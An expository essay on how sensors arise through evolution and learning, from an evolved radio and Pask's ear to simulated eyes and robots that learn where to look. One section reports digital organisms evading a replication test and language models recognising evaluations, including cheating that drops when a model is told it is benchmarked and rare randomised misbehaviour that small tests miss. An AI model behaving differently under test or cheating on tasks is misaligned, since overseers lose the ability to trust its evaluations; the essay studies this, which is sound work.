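An oscillator needs no input, so the search had added an observation channel to a system that was supposed to have none. The meter was measuring the circuit's real output, so the search had not tampered with the evaluator. The fault was in the score, which could not distinguish generating a signal from relaying an outside one. A longer sample might have revealed the difference, as the oscilloscope later did.

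Changes in the laboratory revealed that other circuits Layzell evolved depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to reach 0 volts. Another stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. It worked again, with the iron on or off, only if the PC set its switches afresh in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that it needed some initial electric charge. When they replaced the transistors in the evolved oscillators with nominally identical ones, the frequency shifted by as much as 30%.

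Simulation helped explain only some of these circuits' behavior. A simulated version of the circuit that needed the oscilloscope worked once it included a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, which confirmed that the instrument had been acting as a resistor. But simulated versions of the 25 kHz oscillators failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance that the physical circuits should have contained. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how those circuits kept time.

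Designers could avoid such surprises by restricting what the search may use. Bird and Layzell accept that this would make the circuits easier to understand, but it would also rule out unconventional designs, including new sensors.

### Pask's ear and the conditions for a new sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that their radio was only the second device to acquire a sensor in roughly the way animals do. In nature, a part that serves one purpose often takes on another, without anyone specifying the new use in advance. For example, the small bones that carry sound in the mammalian middle ear evolved from bones that supported the gills of fish and later the jaw.

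The first such device, in their view, was an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited electric current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it drew more current and tended to last, while unused threads dissolved. Some electrodes drove an output that a person could judge. If the person liked the result, the dish received more current, so more threads could grow.

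The growing threads were also sensitive to temperature, chemistry, vibration and magnetic fields. A structure that responded to one of these in a way that pleased the trainer was more likely to survive. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew one that could detect magnetism and another that responded to acidity.

In Pask's experiment, the trainer was rewarding the ability to hear. Layzell was rewarding oscillation, and the radio was a way to score without oscillating. What the two devices have in common is that neither experimenter specified which physical effect would carry the information. Bird and Layzell name three conditions that a device must meet before selection can form a new sensor in it:

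- it is situated in the physical world;
- its basic parts have no fixed functions;
- those parts are sensitive to a wide range of stimuli.

The evolvable motherboard met the second condition because nothing confined the transistors to their normal operating ranges or assigned them particular functions. Even the switches meant to connect the transistors became part of the radio. But we can't conclude from two successful devices that all three conditions are necessary. We would also need an argument for why devices without them fail. Bird and Layzell's most developed argument of this kind concerns simulation.

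### Can a simulation produce a new sensor?

To simulate a sensor, an experimenter has to specify how each stimulus changes the sensor's state, and has to leave out most of the world because simulating all of it would take too much computation. Bird and Layzell conclude that every possible interaction between a simulated agent and its environment exists from the start, so evolution can only choose among them. The Sussex robot, with its 256 possible pairs of eyes, fits this description well.

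They argue that a new sensor arises when the device, not the experimenter, determines which of the endless disturbances in its environment count as signals. In their view, picking a stimulus from a finite list does not construct a sensor, even if the sensor might be new from the agent's point of view.

The model Taylor presented the following year weakens the first step of this argument. Its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. A genome constrains what the grid does, rather than describing a body with sensors attached, and the organism's body is whatever activity results. The body and its surroundings follow the same rules, so the experimenter doesn't need to specify how each stimulus affects a sensor. In principle, an organism can therefore evolve to exploit almost any process the grid supports.

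Taylor's organisms would therefore come close to meeting two of the three conditions inside a computer, because their parts would have no fixed functions and would be open to many influences. But the other step of Bird and Layzell's argument still holds, since a grid contains no radio waves unless somebody writes rules that produce them. Taylor suggests adding realism gradually, for example through conservation of matter or a flow of energy, but the designer would still choose each addition. The published abstract describes the design and its expected advantages but doesn't describe a sensor that evolved in it.

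Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, takes the opposite approach and adds physical hardware. Braccini agrees with Bird and Layzell that most work on evolving sensors only selects from a library supplied by the designer, and puts this down mainly to the difficulty of changing physical sensors. The proposed solution is an extra layer, the metasensor, between the world and an existing robot. It has two parts:

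- The hardware consists of sensors that are as unselective as possible. One candidate is an electric-field sensor that covers frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz.
- The software, which could be a recurrent neural network, turns the signals into inputs that the robot can accept. It keeps searching for a conversion that makes the robot do its task, while the robot's own control program stays the same.

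Braccini writes the robot's input as

I_R(t+1) = f(E(t), U_M(t), A_R(t), t),

where E is the state of the environment, U_M is the internal state of the metasensor and A_R is the robot's action. Because U_M can depend on its own past values, the metasensor can combine new signals with old ones. The function f can also change over time, so the same signal can come to mean something else to the robot.

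A metasensor would be physical and sensitive to many stimuli, but someone would still have chosen its sensors. The evolved radio, by contrast, got its aerial from a part of the board that nobody had intended as a sensor. Braccini reports no experiments and leaves open whether a metasensor could do more than recombine what the designer supplied, so the idea is not yet evidence against Bird and Layzell.

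Like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the metasensor can feed the robot any signal, accurate or not, as long as the signal produces the right behaviour. If the evaluator also reads that signal, the search could raise the score by faking the signal. Braccini does not specify which data the evaluator would use.

### Unplanned information in simulated worlds

As Bird and Layzell point out, a programmer determines what a simulated agent can interact with, but the programmer may not know everything the program allows. An agent that cannot grow a new sensor may still get information the programmer did not plan for through the inputs it already has.

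*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises from researchers who run evolution in software. In one experiment, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Each network met the objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The experimenters reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not encode the answer in the networks. Some of the best networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

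The explanation was that food and poison always alternated. A network could get every answer right by inferring the next object from its most recent reward, without needing to see it. The experimenters fixed this by randomizing the order.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria's experiment, from the same collection, shows what can happen when the evaluator is detectable. His digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed with one another. Performing tasks let them run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the benefit of robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

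Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant into an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as intended, and then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate in the test. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but no organism had to understand that it was being tested. The test removed fast replicators unless they happened to halt on the test inputs, so those that halted survived to multiply. Detecting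 the inputs was useful for the same reason as detecting the inspector in the cleaning-robot example.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without revealing its higher speed. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one that passed could benefit from the task until the next mutation.

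This method of evasion didn't require any information about the test. Ofria had removed the cue that let organisms recognise the test, but each test was still only a brief sample of an organism's behaviour. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The measurement no longer depended on a separate test that an organism could detect or pass by luck.

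Accounts like these can show that a search is able to find an unplanned channel, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had no surprise to report. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intended to select and what they actually selected, but they have no count of the experiments in which it didn't occur. The radio experiment comes closer to providing a rate because the number of runs is known, but Bird and Layzell do not report how many of the circuits were radios.

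### Language models that recognize tests

Larger samples exist for language models, since developers test each new model thousands of times. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real users' prompts. Yet more than 93.9% of the models' responses under evaluation showed no sign of suspecting a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also looks for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that readouts of the model's internal activity connect its recognition of a test to a concrete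 choice. As cheema objects, the report gives little or no indication of how much that recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For a small outside experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This measures how the models respond when told about a test, not how well they detect one, and peralice calls the result tentative.

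Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could do something like what Ofria's organisms did after he randomized their inputs. Researchers asked the model to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of its responses. When the prompt contained a random identifier or a procedure for generating randomness, the model took the action at a rate above zero but below 1%. In three other settings, where it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. The model was following instructions, so the experiment measured its ability and not its inclination. Rare misbehaviour is a concern because a test of limited size could miss it. If a model misbehaved in one response in 100,000, a test of 4,000 responses would have about a 4% chance of catching it, but the behaviour would occur about ten times per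 million responses after release.

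## Simulated evolution of sensors together with behaviour

The evolved radio picked up a signal that no designer had listed as an input. The experiments below gave the search less freedom, because a designer specified the possible sensors and the search chose among them while also shaping the agent's behaviour. *Concurrently Evolving Sensor Morphology and Control for a Hexapod Robot* (Parker and Nathan, 2010) was one of the earlier studies to test the results on a physical robot.

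### A six-legged robot and two soft ones

Parker and Nathan's robot had to cross a walled area three metres square, past eight low boxes, to reach an ultraviolet lamp. An infrared lamp at another wall could serve as a landmark. The robot carried a plate with room for twelve sensors: four touch feelers, four infrared detectors and four ultraviolet detectors. Each sensor reported only whether it had detected something. The controller had one rule per sensor, which specified the gait to use when that sensor fired, and a thirteenth rule for when none did.

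A genetic algorithm encoded each robot in 212 bits, which set the sensors that were on, their angles, the range of the light detectors and the gait for each rule. It bred 256 candidates for 512 generations in simulation, separately for each layout of boxes. A robot that reached the lamp within 300 steps scored

fitness = 50 · (sensors switched off) + 50 · (300 − steps taken) + a bonus.

A robot that failed scored higher the closer it got. With the two factors of 50, a sensor made up for its penalty only if it saved at least one step.

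The algorithm solved six of the seven layouts, and none of the six designs used the infrared lamp. Parker and Nathan had expected the robot to steer by that lamp until it had a clear path to the ultraviolet one. But the ultraviolet lamp was visible over the boxes, so a detector mounted at an angle to the robot's heading could help the robot get around the boxes as well as find the goal. The infrared detectors probably helped too little to justify their price.

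Parker and Nathan built the six designs, and five reached the goal. They attribute the other design's failure to its complexity, saying that it had four sensors and five rules and that every extra sensor added noise. This explanation is doubtful, because in the paper's drawings the design with four sensors and five rules is a different one, which worked.

In *Beyond Body Shape and Brain*, Ferigo, Iacca and Medvet evolved sensors for two simulated robots made of soft squares that swell and shrink. One robot was a worm of seven squares and the other a two-legged shape of 22. Each square could carry sensors for its own area, its velocity, contact with the ground and the distance to nearby objects, which served as vision. A robot's score was its average speed over uneven ground.

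The search set the weights of a neural network, and a sensor counted as present only if its weights were large enough. In one version, the search had to keep exactly 20 of the worm's 23 possible sensors and 30 of the biped's 37. These robots did not differ significantly in speed from robots with every sensor. The value of sensing also depended on the body. A worm with only a few area sensors was far slower than one with every sensor, while the biped lost less speed.

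Ferigo and colleagues also report that evolution favoured vision, because every vision sensor survived in every run, compared with about three quarters of the biped's area sensors. Their counting method weakens this result. In that test, the search could switch off each reading separately, and a sensor counted as kept if any of its readings survived. A vision sensor had three readings, a velocity sensor two and the other types one. If the search had kept each reading with a probability of 80%, whatever its type, about 96% of velocity sensors and 99% of vision sensors would have survived, close to the reported 96 to 97% and 100%.

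### Growing eyes from one photoreceptor

*What if Eye...?* is a much larger experiment with a biological purpose. Real animals use their eyes for many tasks, so biologists find it hard to tell which need produced which feature. In a simulation, an eye can evolve for a single task.

The agent is a small sphere that controls its speed and heading. Its genome has three groups of genes:

- Morphological genes set the number of eyes, how far they spread around the body and their field of view.
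- Optical genes set the number of photoreceptors, the size of the pupil, and the shape and refractive index of an optical element that can bend light.
- Neural genes set the number of neurons and how many past images the agent can use.

The genome allows more than 10^20 combinations, although each experiment lets only some of the genes change.

The outer loop is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples new designs around a moving average and stretches the sampling in directions that have scored well. It runs for 50 to 100 generations with 16 agents in each. The inner loop is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains each agent's network from scratch for up to a million steps. The genome contains no network weights, so offspring inherit eyes and the capacity to learn but no learned behaviour.

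In the navigation task, the agent has to get through a maze with striped walls as fast as it can. In the detection task, it has to reach a "food" sphere and avoid "poison" spheres that differ only in the orientation of a fine pattern. The rewards at each step are

R(navigation) = λ(‖x_t − x_0‖ − ‖x_{t−1} − x_0‖) + w_g + w_c,

R(detection) = −λ(‖x_t − x_f‖ − ‖x_{t−1} − x_f‖) + w_g + w_a + w_c.

Here x_t is the agent's position, x_0 its starting point and x_f the position of the food. The first term rewards progress away from the start or towards the food. The others apply only when the agent reaches the goal (w_g), touches poison (w_a) or hits a wall (w_c). During training, λ is 0.25, reaching the goal adds 1, and touching poison and hitting a wall each subtract 1.

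The outer loop's fitness has the same form but different weights. The goal adds 10, poison subtracts 10, walls subtract 2, and λ is 1.5. A training episode ends when the agent reaches a sphere. In a fitness test, the sphere reappears somewhere else and the agent carries on, so an agent that can keep finding food scores higher than one that finds it once by luck. The fitness is the average over six such tests.

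Both populations started from an agent with one eye and one photoreceptor. In the maze, the first successful agents had many single-photoreceptor eyes around the body, much like an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many agents began to have fewer eyes with more photoreceptors in each. They ended with seven widely spaced eyes of four photoreceptors each, covering 135° in total. This arrangement is closer to the "eyelets" of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects, than to a typical compound eye. In the detection task, the agents ended with two forward-facing camera-type eyes, each with a 15-by-15 grid of photoreceptors.

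Five runs with different random seeds support the split, but part of the contrast was built into the setup. Because the maze is essentially flat, the navigation agents could add photoreceptors only in a horizontal row, so they could not have evolved a square grid. The fair comparison is the number of photoreceptors across, four versus fifteen, which is still a large difference.

### How the lens appeared

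A second experiment kept the detection agents' eyes in place and evolved only their optics. In simplified form, the image that reaches the agent is

image = r² · S(H ∗ X) + N,

where X is the scene, H is the blur, S is the response of the sensor, r is the radius of the pupil and N is noise. A smaller pupil gives a sharper image but lets in less light. Halving the radius cuts the light to a quarter, while the noise stays the same.

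For the first 30 generations, only the pupil could change. It shrank from fully open to nearly a pinhole, and fitness levelled off because the images had become sharp but dark. Then the optical element could mutate too. Fitness dropped at first, because random shapes scatter light. By generation 50, the elements had become slightly convex, and they then became focusing lenses behind larger pupils. The agents with pinholes had found food only occasionally, by chance, but by generation 130 the agents with lenses found it reliably.

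The fitness function does not include sharpness or brightness, so the lens emerged only because it helped agents find food. But the designers had already supplied an element that could bend light, a four-by-four grid of adjustable heights, and the search found a useful shape for it. Bird and Layzell distinguished this kind of selection, in which the designer supplies the options, from constructing a new sensor. There are still enough options here for the result to be informative.

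### Sharper eyes and bigger networks

The third experiment trained agents with many combinations of visual acuity and network size, without evolving them, on the two earlier tasks and on a tracking task with moving spheres. With poor acuity, performance reached a limit that adding neurons could not raise. Sharper eyes also soon stopped helping when the network was small. Detection needed notably sharper eyes than navigation or tracking. A longer memory for past images could partly make up for a smaller network, especially in tracking.

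The published version summarizes the effect of network size with power laws, where N is the number of network parameters:

- navigation: L = 0.0095 · N^0.69
- detection: L = 0.00731 · N^0.74
- tracking: L = 0.0243 · N^0.59

The exponents are hard to interpret because the paper describes the relationship as one of performance in some places and of task error in others. Taken at face value, they mean that doubling the network multiplies L by about 1.6 in navigation, 1.7 in detection and 1.5 in tracking, but an error should fall as networks grow. The ceiling is therefore a more useful finding than the exponents. A simple explanation for it is that a larger network still can't tell food from poison if both produce the same blurred image.

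### Why joint search is hard

Suppose someone remounts a robot's camera upside down. The image contains the same information, so the best achievable score is unchanged. But left and right have swapped, so the old policy now steers into obstacles. A search that tests the new mounting with the old policy will therefore reject it.

Ferigo and colleagues recorded a milder case. In another version of their experiment, the search could vary the number of sensors, and the robots began with none. A built-in sine wave gave the controller a rhythm, so the biped quickly learned to move without sensing anything. Then sensors began to switch on and its speed fell, until the search had tried about 150 candidates. The sensors started to help only after the controller had adjusted.

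The encoding probably made this drop worse. A biped's sensor stayed off until one of its weights exceeded 2.87 in absolute value, so each new sensor strongly influenced the muscles as soon as it turned on. A different encoding might have let sensors start with small weights. The drop did not appear when the number of sensors was fixed from the start.

Nested loops avoid the problem by training a new policy for each design. So when fitness fell in the lens experiment, the cause was poor lenses, not outdated policies. But this method takes a lot of computation. Sixteen agents over 50 generations need 800 training runs of up to a million simulated steps each, and *What if Eye...?* repeated each experiment five times. To save time, the paper also gave its agents their previous action and a signal indicating whether they were touching something. They could solve the tasks without these inputs,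 but training was almost twice as fast with them. The million-step limit still favours eyes that are easy to learn with.

Atanov, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras*, replaced the inner loop with a single policy that works for many designs. Their sensors are one-pixel cameras, or small grids of them, and seven numbers describe the position, direction and field of view of each. Let θ stand for all these numbers. At the start of each episode, a "design policy" draws a θ from a bell curve. The control policy then acts with those sensors and receives θ as an input, so it can tell which design it is using. Training looks for the φ and w that maximize

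E over θ ~ π_φ of E over episodes with π_w(a | o, θ) of the total reward,

where φ describes the bell curve and w the control policy. One reward improves both. Because the bell curve is narrow, the control policy needs to handle only designs close to the current one, and the curve moves gradually towards better ones. The upside-down camera would be much less of a problem for such a policy, provided that it had practised with similar mountings.

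This search improved 82.5% of the random designs it started from, but it can stop at a design that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. With two photoreceptors on a simulated walking figure, it reached a reward of 562 out of a possible 1,000 from one starting design and 375 from another.

Sensor placement had a large effect. In simulated copies of real homes, agents with 32 well-placed photoreceptors matched an agent with a 128-by-128-pixel camera and the same small network, although the camera did better with a larger network. Some badly placed photoreceptors were about as useful as none. Placement also mattered for an ordinary camera. When agents had to reach given coordinates, an agent with a camera in the simulator's default position scored 0.447 on a measure of successful, direct routes, and a blind agent scored 0.445. Moving the camera to the position the search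 found raised the score to 0.518. Atanov and colleagues also put 64 photoreceptors on a real robot, which found a ball in an unfamiliar room after training only in the simulator.

### Following the slope

Anand, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators*, calculate how the score changes as a design changes, instead of testing designs by trial and error. Here θ is the design, φ\*(θ) is the best policy for it, and J is the score of the design. The slope has two parts:

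dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ).

The first part is the effect of changing the design while the policy stays the same, and the second is the effect of the policy adjusting to the new design. Anand and colleagues obtain dφ\*/dθ from the condition that no small change to a fully trained policy can improve it.

If the policy and the design share the same objective, apart from fixed costs such as the price of equipment, the second part is zero, because small changes to a fully trained policy make almost no difference to its performance. The old policy therefore does nearly as well as a retrained one after a very small turn of a camera. It may do far worse after a large change, such as a new eye or an upside-down mounting, and the slope can't be used to predict this.

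Anand and colleagues tested the method on a supply network, where the design consists of the capacities for receiving, moving and delivering stock. The method beat two trial-and-error methods, Bayesian optimization and an evolution strategy, when each could evaluate 100 designs, and its lead grew with the size of the network. When they penalized the design, but not the policy, for unmet orders, the second part of the slope was no longer zero, and including it improved the results. The method needs designs that vary smoothly and a simulator that can calculate slopes, and it has not yet been shown to work for sensors.

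Newatia and colleagues compared several kinds of co-design method using equal computing budgets. No method was best on every task, and many tasks remain far from solved. They also note that, when computation is limited, training a policy for a fixed body can work better than searching over bodies and policies together.

### When less vision is enough

A search may also leave out good vision because something else limits the agent. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) trained simulated predators with three ranges of vision, five speeds and three levels of planning (how much weight training gives to later rewards). They set the ranges of vision themselves and did not use a search to choose them. The table shows how many prey a predator of average speed caught in 10,000 steps.

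| Range of vision | Low planning | Medium planning | High planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

Switching from short to long vision adds 24 catches for a predator that plans little and 92 for one that plans well. Planning makes almost no difference to a predator that can see only a short distance. When Pratt and colleagues subtracted a large enough energy penalty for vision, the best predator had short sight and planned little. An outer loop that tests sensors with a weak policy can therefore score a good sensor too low and pick a short-sighted design, for which improving the policy then brings little benefit.

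*Paleoinspired Vision* studies colour vision without an agent that acts. It represents each light-sensitive pigment in the eye by the wavelength it responds to most. Gradient descent shifts these wavelengths by at most half a nanometre per pass through the data, while a network learns to label the parts of an image. The score is the overlap between the regions the network labels and the correct ones.

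In simulated dim light, an eye with two pigments scored 30.5% after this process, and an eye with four scored 26.3%. *Paleoinspired Vision* connects this to early mammals, which lost two of their four pigments while they were active at night. But the four-pigment eye also did worse before any wavelengths had shifted, scoring 19.9% against 27.0%. At that stage it had both of the other eye's pigments plus two more, which a perfect learner could have ignored. Unless the model adds more noise to each pigment when there are more of them, the gap reflects how well the network learned to use the eye's signals, not a lack of information in them.

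The same model searched for red apples among leaves. The score measured how well the fruit stayed hidden, so lower was better. In bright light, normal colour vision did best, at 0.208, against 0.237 and 0.254 for two forms of weak colour vision. In the dimmest light, both weak forms did better than normal vision, at 0.324 against 0.355. Complete red or green blindness was worse than normal vision at every light level. These results support the idea that colour-weak primates see better in the dark, but only for the milder forms of colour weakness.

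### Where the scores came from

| Study | What varied | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Nathan | Which sensors were on, their angles and ranges | True position, steps taken, number of sensors off |
| Ferigo and colleagues | Which sensors were on | True distance travelled |
| *What if Eye...?* | Number, placement and optics of eyes | True positions and collisions |
| Atanov and colleagues | Placement, direction and field of view | Task reward from the simulator |
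| Pratt and colleagues | Preset range of vision, speed and planning | Number of prey caught |
| *Paleoinspired Vision* | Wavelengths of pigments | Correct labels for each image |
| Newatia and colleagues | In the robotics tasks, limbs, torsos and hands | Task reward from the simulator |
| Anand and colleagues | Capacities of a supply network | Simulated sales and costs |

Only the first four studies and *Paleoinspired Vision* optimized sensors. In all five, the sensors affected what the policy received but not the data used to compute the score. For example, a smaller pupil darkened the agent's image but did not change the agent's distance from the food. A new sensor could therefore raise the score only by changing what the agent or the network did, except through the hexapod's bonus for unused sensors. In the first Sussex experiment, by contrast, the score included the brightness that the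 robot's own eyes recorded.

Some agents sensed things close to what was being scored. The soft robots could measure their own velocity, and the agents in *What if Eye...?* could detect collisions. But the evaluator used data from the simulator, so a false sensor reading would have misled only the agent. These experiments are good evidence that selection specializes sensors for a task, but they don't show whether a search would tamper with its reward input, because none of the searches could.

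### What a specialized eye misses

Specialization removes abilities that the score doesn't reward. The eyes that evolved in the maze have too few photoreceptors to resolve a fine pattern at a distance, and the acuity experiment suggests that a larger network would not help these agents tell food from poison. The detection agents, by contrast, cannot see a wall beside them because both of their eyes face forward.

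When the task changes, a designer can retrain the policy, but retraining cannot recover information that the sensors don't record. This loss is easy to overlook before the change, because an agent with a specialized eye scores very well on the task the eye evolved for.

Parker and Nathan found that robots evolved for one layout of boxes failed in the others. That test changed the layout but kept both the sensors and the rules, so it can't show whether the sensors or the rules caused the failure. Atanov and colleagues compared the same sensor designs across pairs of tasks for the same body. Designs that did well on one task usually did well on the other, but some did not, especially on the walking figure, where the two tasks were standing and walking. Atanov and colleagues suggest adding a term to the objective that discourages such narrow designs. Scoring each design on several tasks, which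 *What if Eye...?* proposes for future experiments, would also discourage them.

A search that penalizes designs for each sensor is less likely to keep a spare. Parker and Nathan gave their robot three kinds of stimulus partly because a robot that depends on only one may fail if that one disappears. The search then discarded the infrared detectors, because the ultraviolet lamp never failed during evolution. If it had failed with the real robot, the robot could still have steered by the infrared lamp, but none of the six designs could have detected it.

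## Robots and networks that learn where to look

An evolved eye stays the same for the agent's whole life, but an agent with a movable camera can decide at every moment where to point it. Teaching the agent to aim the camera well is harder than teaching it to walk. A step towards the goal raises the score immediately, but the value of a glance depends on what the camera will find, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

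Some designers add a reward for looking. They might reward the agent for seeing new parts of a room (coverage), for observations it failed to predict (curiosity) or for keeping an object in view (visibility). Others reward only the task and leave the agent to learn through training which glances help. A looking reward gives the agent feedback sooner, but it is only the designer's guess about which observations are useful. A coverage reward encourages a robot to look behind it even when the path to its goal is clear, and a curiosity reward can keep an agent in front of a television that shows static.

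### Bonuses for looking

Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, tested a coverage bonus on a simulated drone that flew through cluttered corridors to a target. The drone knew the target's direction and distance, and in some versions it could turn its depth camera. It earned reward for approaching the target and lost reward for jerky movements and for getting too close to obstacles. One version also received a bonus at each step:

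bonus = λ · (number of small cubes of space seen for the first time),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. The table gives the results in corridors with 30 obstacles. The "local map" is a record of the space within about a metre of the drone, built from recent depth images.

| Version | Reached target | Crashed | Share of space seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 65.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed camera, local map | 85.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
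| Movable camera | 83.2% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Movable camera, local map | 95.4% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Movable camera, local map, bonus | 94.3% | 2.9% | 63.4% |

The bonus raised coverage by 20 points but did not improve the success rate, which fell by 1.1 points. That drop is too small to count as harm, and a drone that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve. Malczyk and colleagues also wanted the coverage for its own sake, so the bonus did part of what they intended.

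The version without the bonus isn't a pure test of task reward, because the paper's formula for the penalty for getting close to obstacles also counts unseen cubes within 40 centimetres of the drone. That drone therefore still had a direct reason to look at the space it was about to enter.

Cheng, Agarwal and Fragkiadaki (2018) had earlier tried a visibility bonus in *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions*. Their simulated robot arm pushed an object to a target while other objects blocked the camera's view. The arm lost 1 point for every step until it succeeded, and in one version it also gained 0.25 points whenever its detector found the object. It succeeded in 71.0% of trials without the bonus and 68.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

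The bonus was too small to make stalling worthwhile, since each extra step still lost at least 0.75 points, but it could have favoured pushes that kept the object visible over faster ones. Cheng and colleagues point to another possible cause, their training method, which is known to work poorly with detailed step-by-step rewards. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In a useful control, a camera that moved at random did no better than a fixed one (55.7% against 55.8%). The learned camera must therefore have gained its advantage by choosing good viewpoints, not just by having more of them.

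### A quadruped with no reward for looking

Gökbakan and colleagues used no looking reward for their quadruped, whose policy steers both its body and its pan-and-tilt camera. The reward at each step is

reward = progress + success bonus − fall penalty − 0.002.

Progress is the decrease in the minimum path cost of a safe route to the goal, scaled to total at most 1 per episode. Reaching the goal adds 1, falling subtracts 2.5, and the last term is a small time penalty.

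Early in training, moving the camera tends to lower the score, because a network that has learned to interpret images from a level camera misreads images from a tilted one. Training then makes the network less likely to move the camera again. The upside-down camera in the previous section caused the same kind of problem.

Gökbakan and colleagues avoid it with the robot's two maps, which they call belief maps. A fixed geometric calculation, not a learned one, converts each pixel of the depth image into a point in space and assigns it to a map cell. Each cell records the estimated height of the ground, the uncertainty of that estimate, how many camera rays have hit the cell, how many have hit the goal marker there and whether the robot has passed through. A pit therefore produces the same kind of entry from any viewpoint. Turning the camera changes which cells the robot fills in, but not how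 the policy should read them.

Training also starts with easy cases. The robot starts near the goal at first, and its starting point moves back along the route after a success and forward after most failures. Training took 900 million steps, or about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

Gökbakan and colleagues compared the learned gaze with a fixed, level camera and with a scripted camera that swept from side to side and up and down. They trained each version five times and tested it in 2,000 episodes per terrain, on layouts not used in training. The table shows how often each version reached the goal.

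| Terrain | Fixed camera | Scripted sweep | Learned gaze | Given the true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms ringed by moats | 5.8% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Slope with sunken bridges | 2.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| Field of pillars | 97.7% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Two bridges, one with a hidden pit | 36.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Platforms with several blocked bridges | 29.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% | 95.3% |
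| Average | 34.5% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |

The fixed camera fails where the crossings lie below its line of sight. Among pillars, which stand at eye level, it does almost as well as the learned gaze, and the sweeping camera does much worse than either. The sweeping camera keeps turning away from the obstacles ahead, and evidence in the fine map loses half its weight in about a second. So the learned gaze does better than the sweeping camera partly because it looks at the right moment, which a coverage bonus doesn't reward.

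The learned gaze also reflects the robot's training. Episodes that began close to the goal timed out more often than those that began far away (7.7% against 0.3%). The robot had learned to survey the terrain first and had rarely practised the steep upward look that a nearby marker can require.

In a more realistic simulator, where the robot had legs that could slip and trip, the learned gaze averaged 92%, the sweep 79% and the fixed camera 38%. Gökbakan and colleagues did not test a physical robot.

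### What happened when the robot had the map

The last column of the table comes from a robot that could read the true map. The network is normally set up so that the policy has no access to that map, and little else changed for this robot.

The training algorithm, PPO, uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. The robot needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the robot will never have. Here the critic received the true map, the goal's position and the type of terrain.

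Actor and critic share one transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It splits its input into 66 pieces, called tokens: 32 from the belief maps, 32 from the true map, one for the robot's own state and one for the critic. In each of three layers, tokens gather information from one another, and an attention mask blocks some of these connections:

- The robot-state token, which produces the action, cannot read the true map or the critic's token.
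- The belief-map tokens cannot read them either. Otherwise, information could pass from the true map to a belief-map token in one layer and on to the actor in the next.
- The critic's token can read everything.

The critic still influences the actor through training, but the actor never receives the true map as input. This kind of mask can also serve as a more general safeguard.

For comparison, Gökbakan and colleagues opened the mask so that the actor could read the true map too. The body, camera, reward and network stayed the same. This robot reached the goal 97.3% of the time, but its camera drifted into a corner of its range and stopped there.

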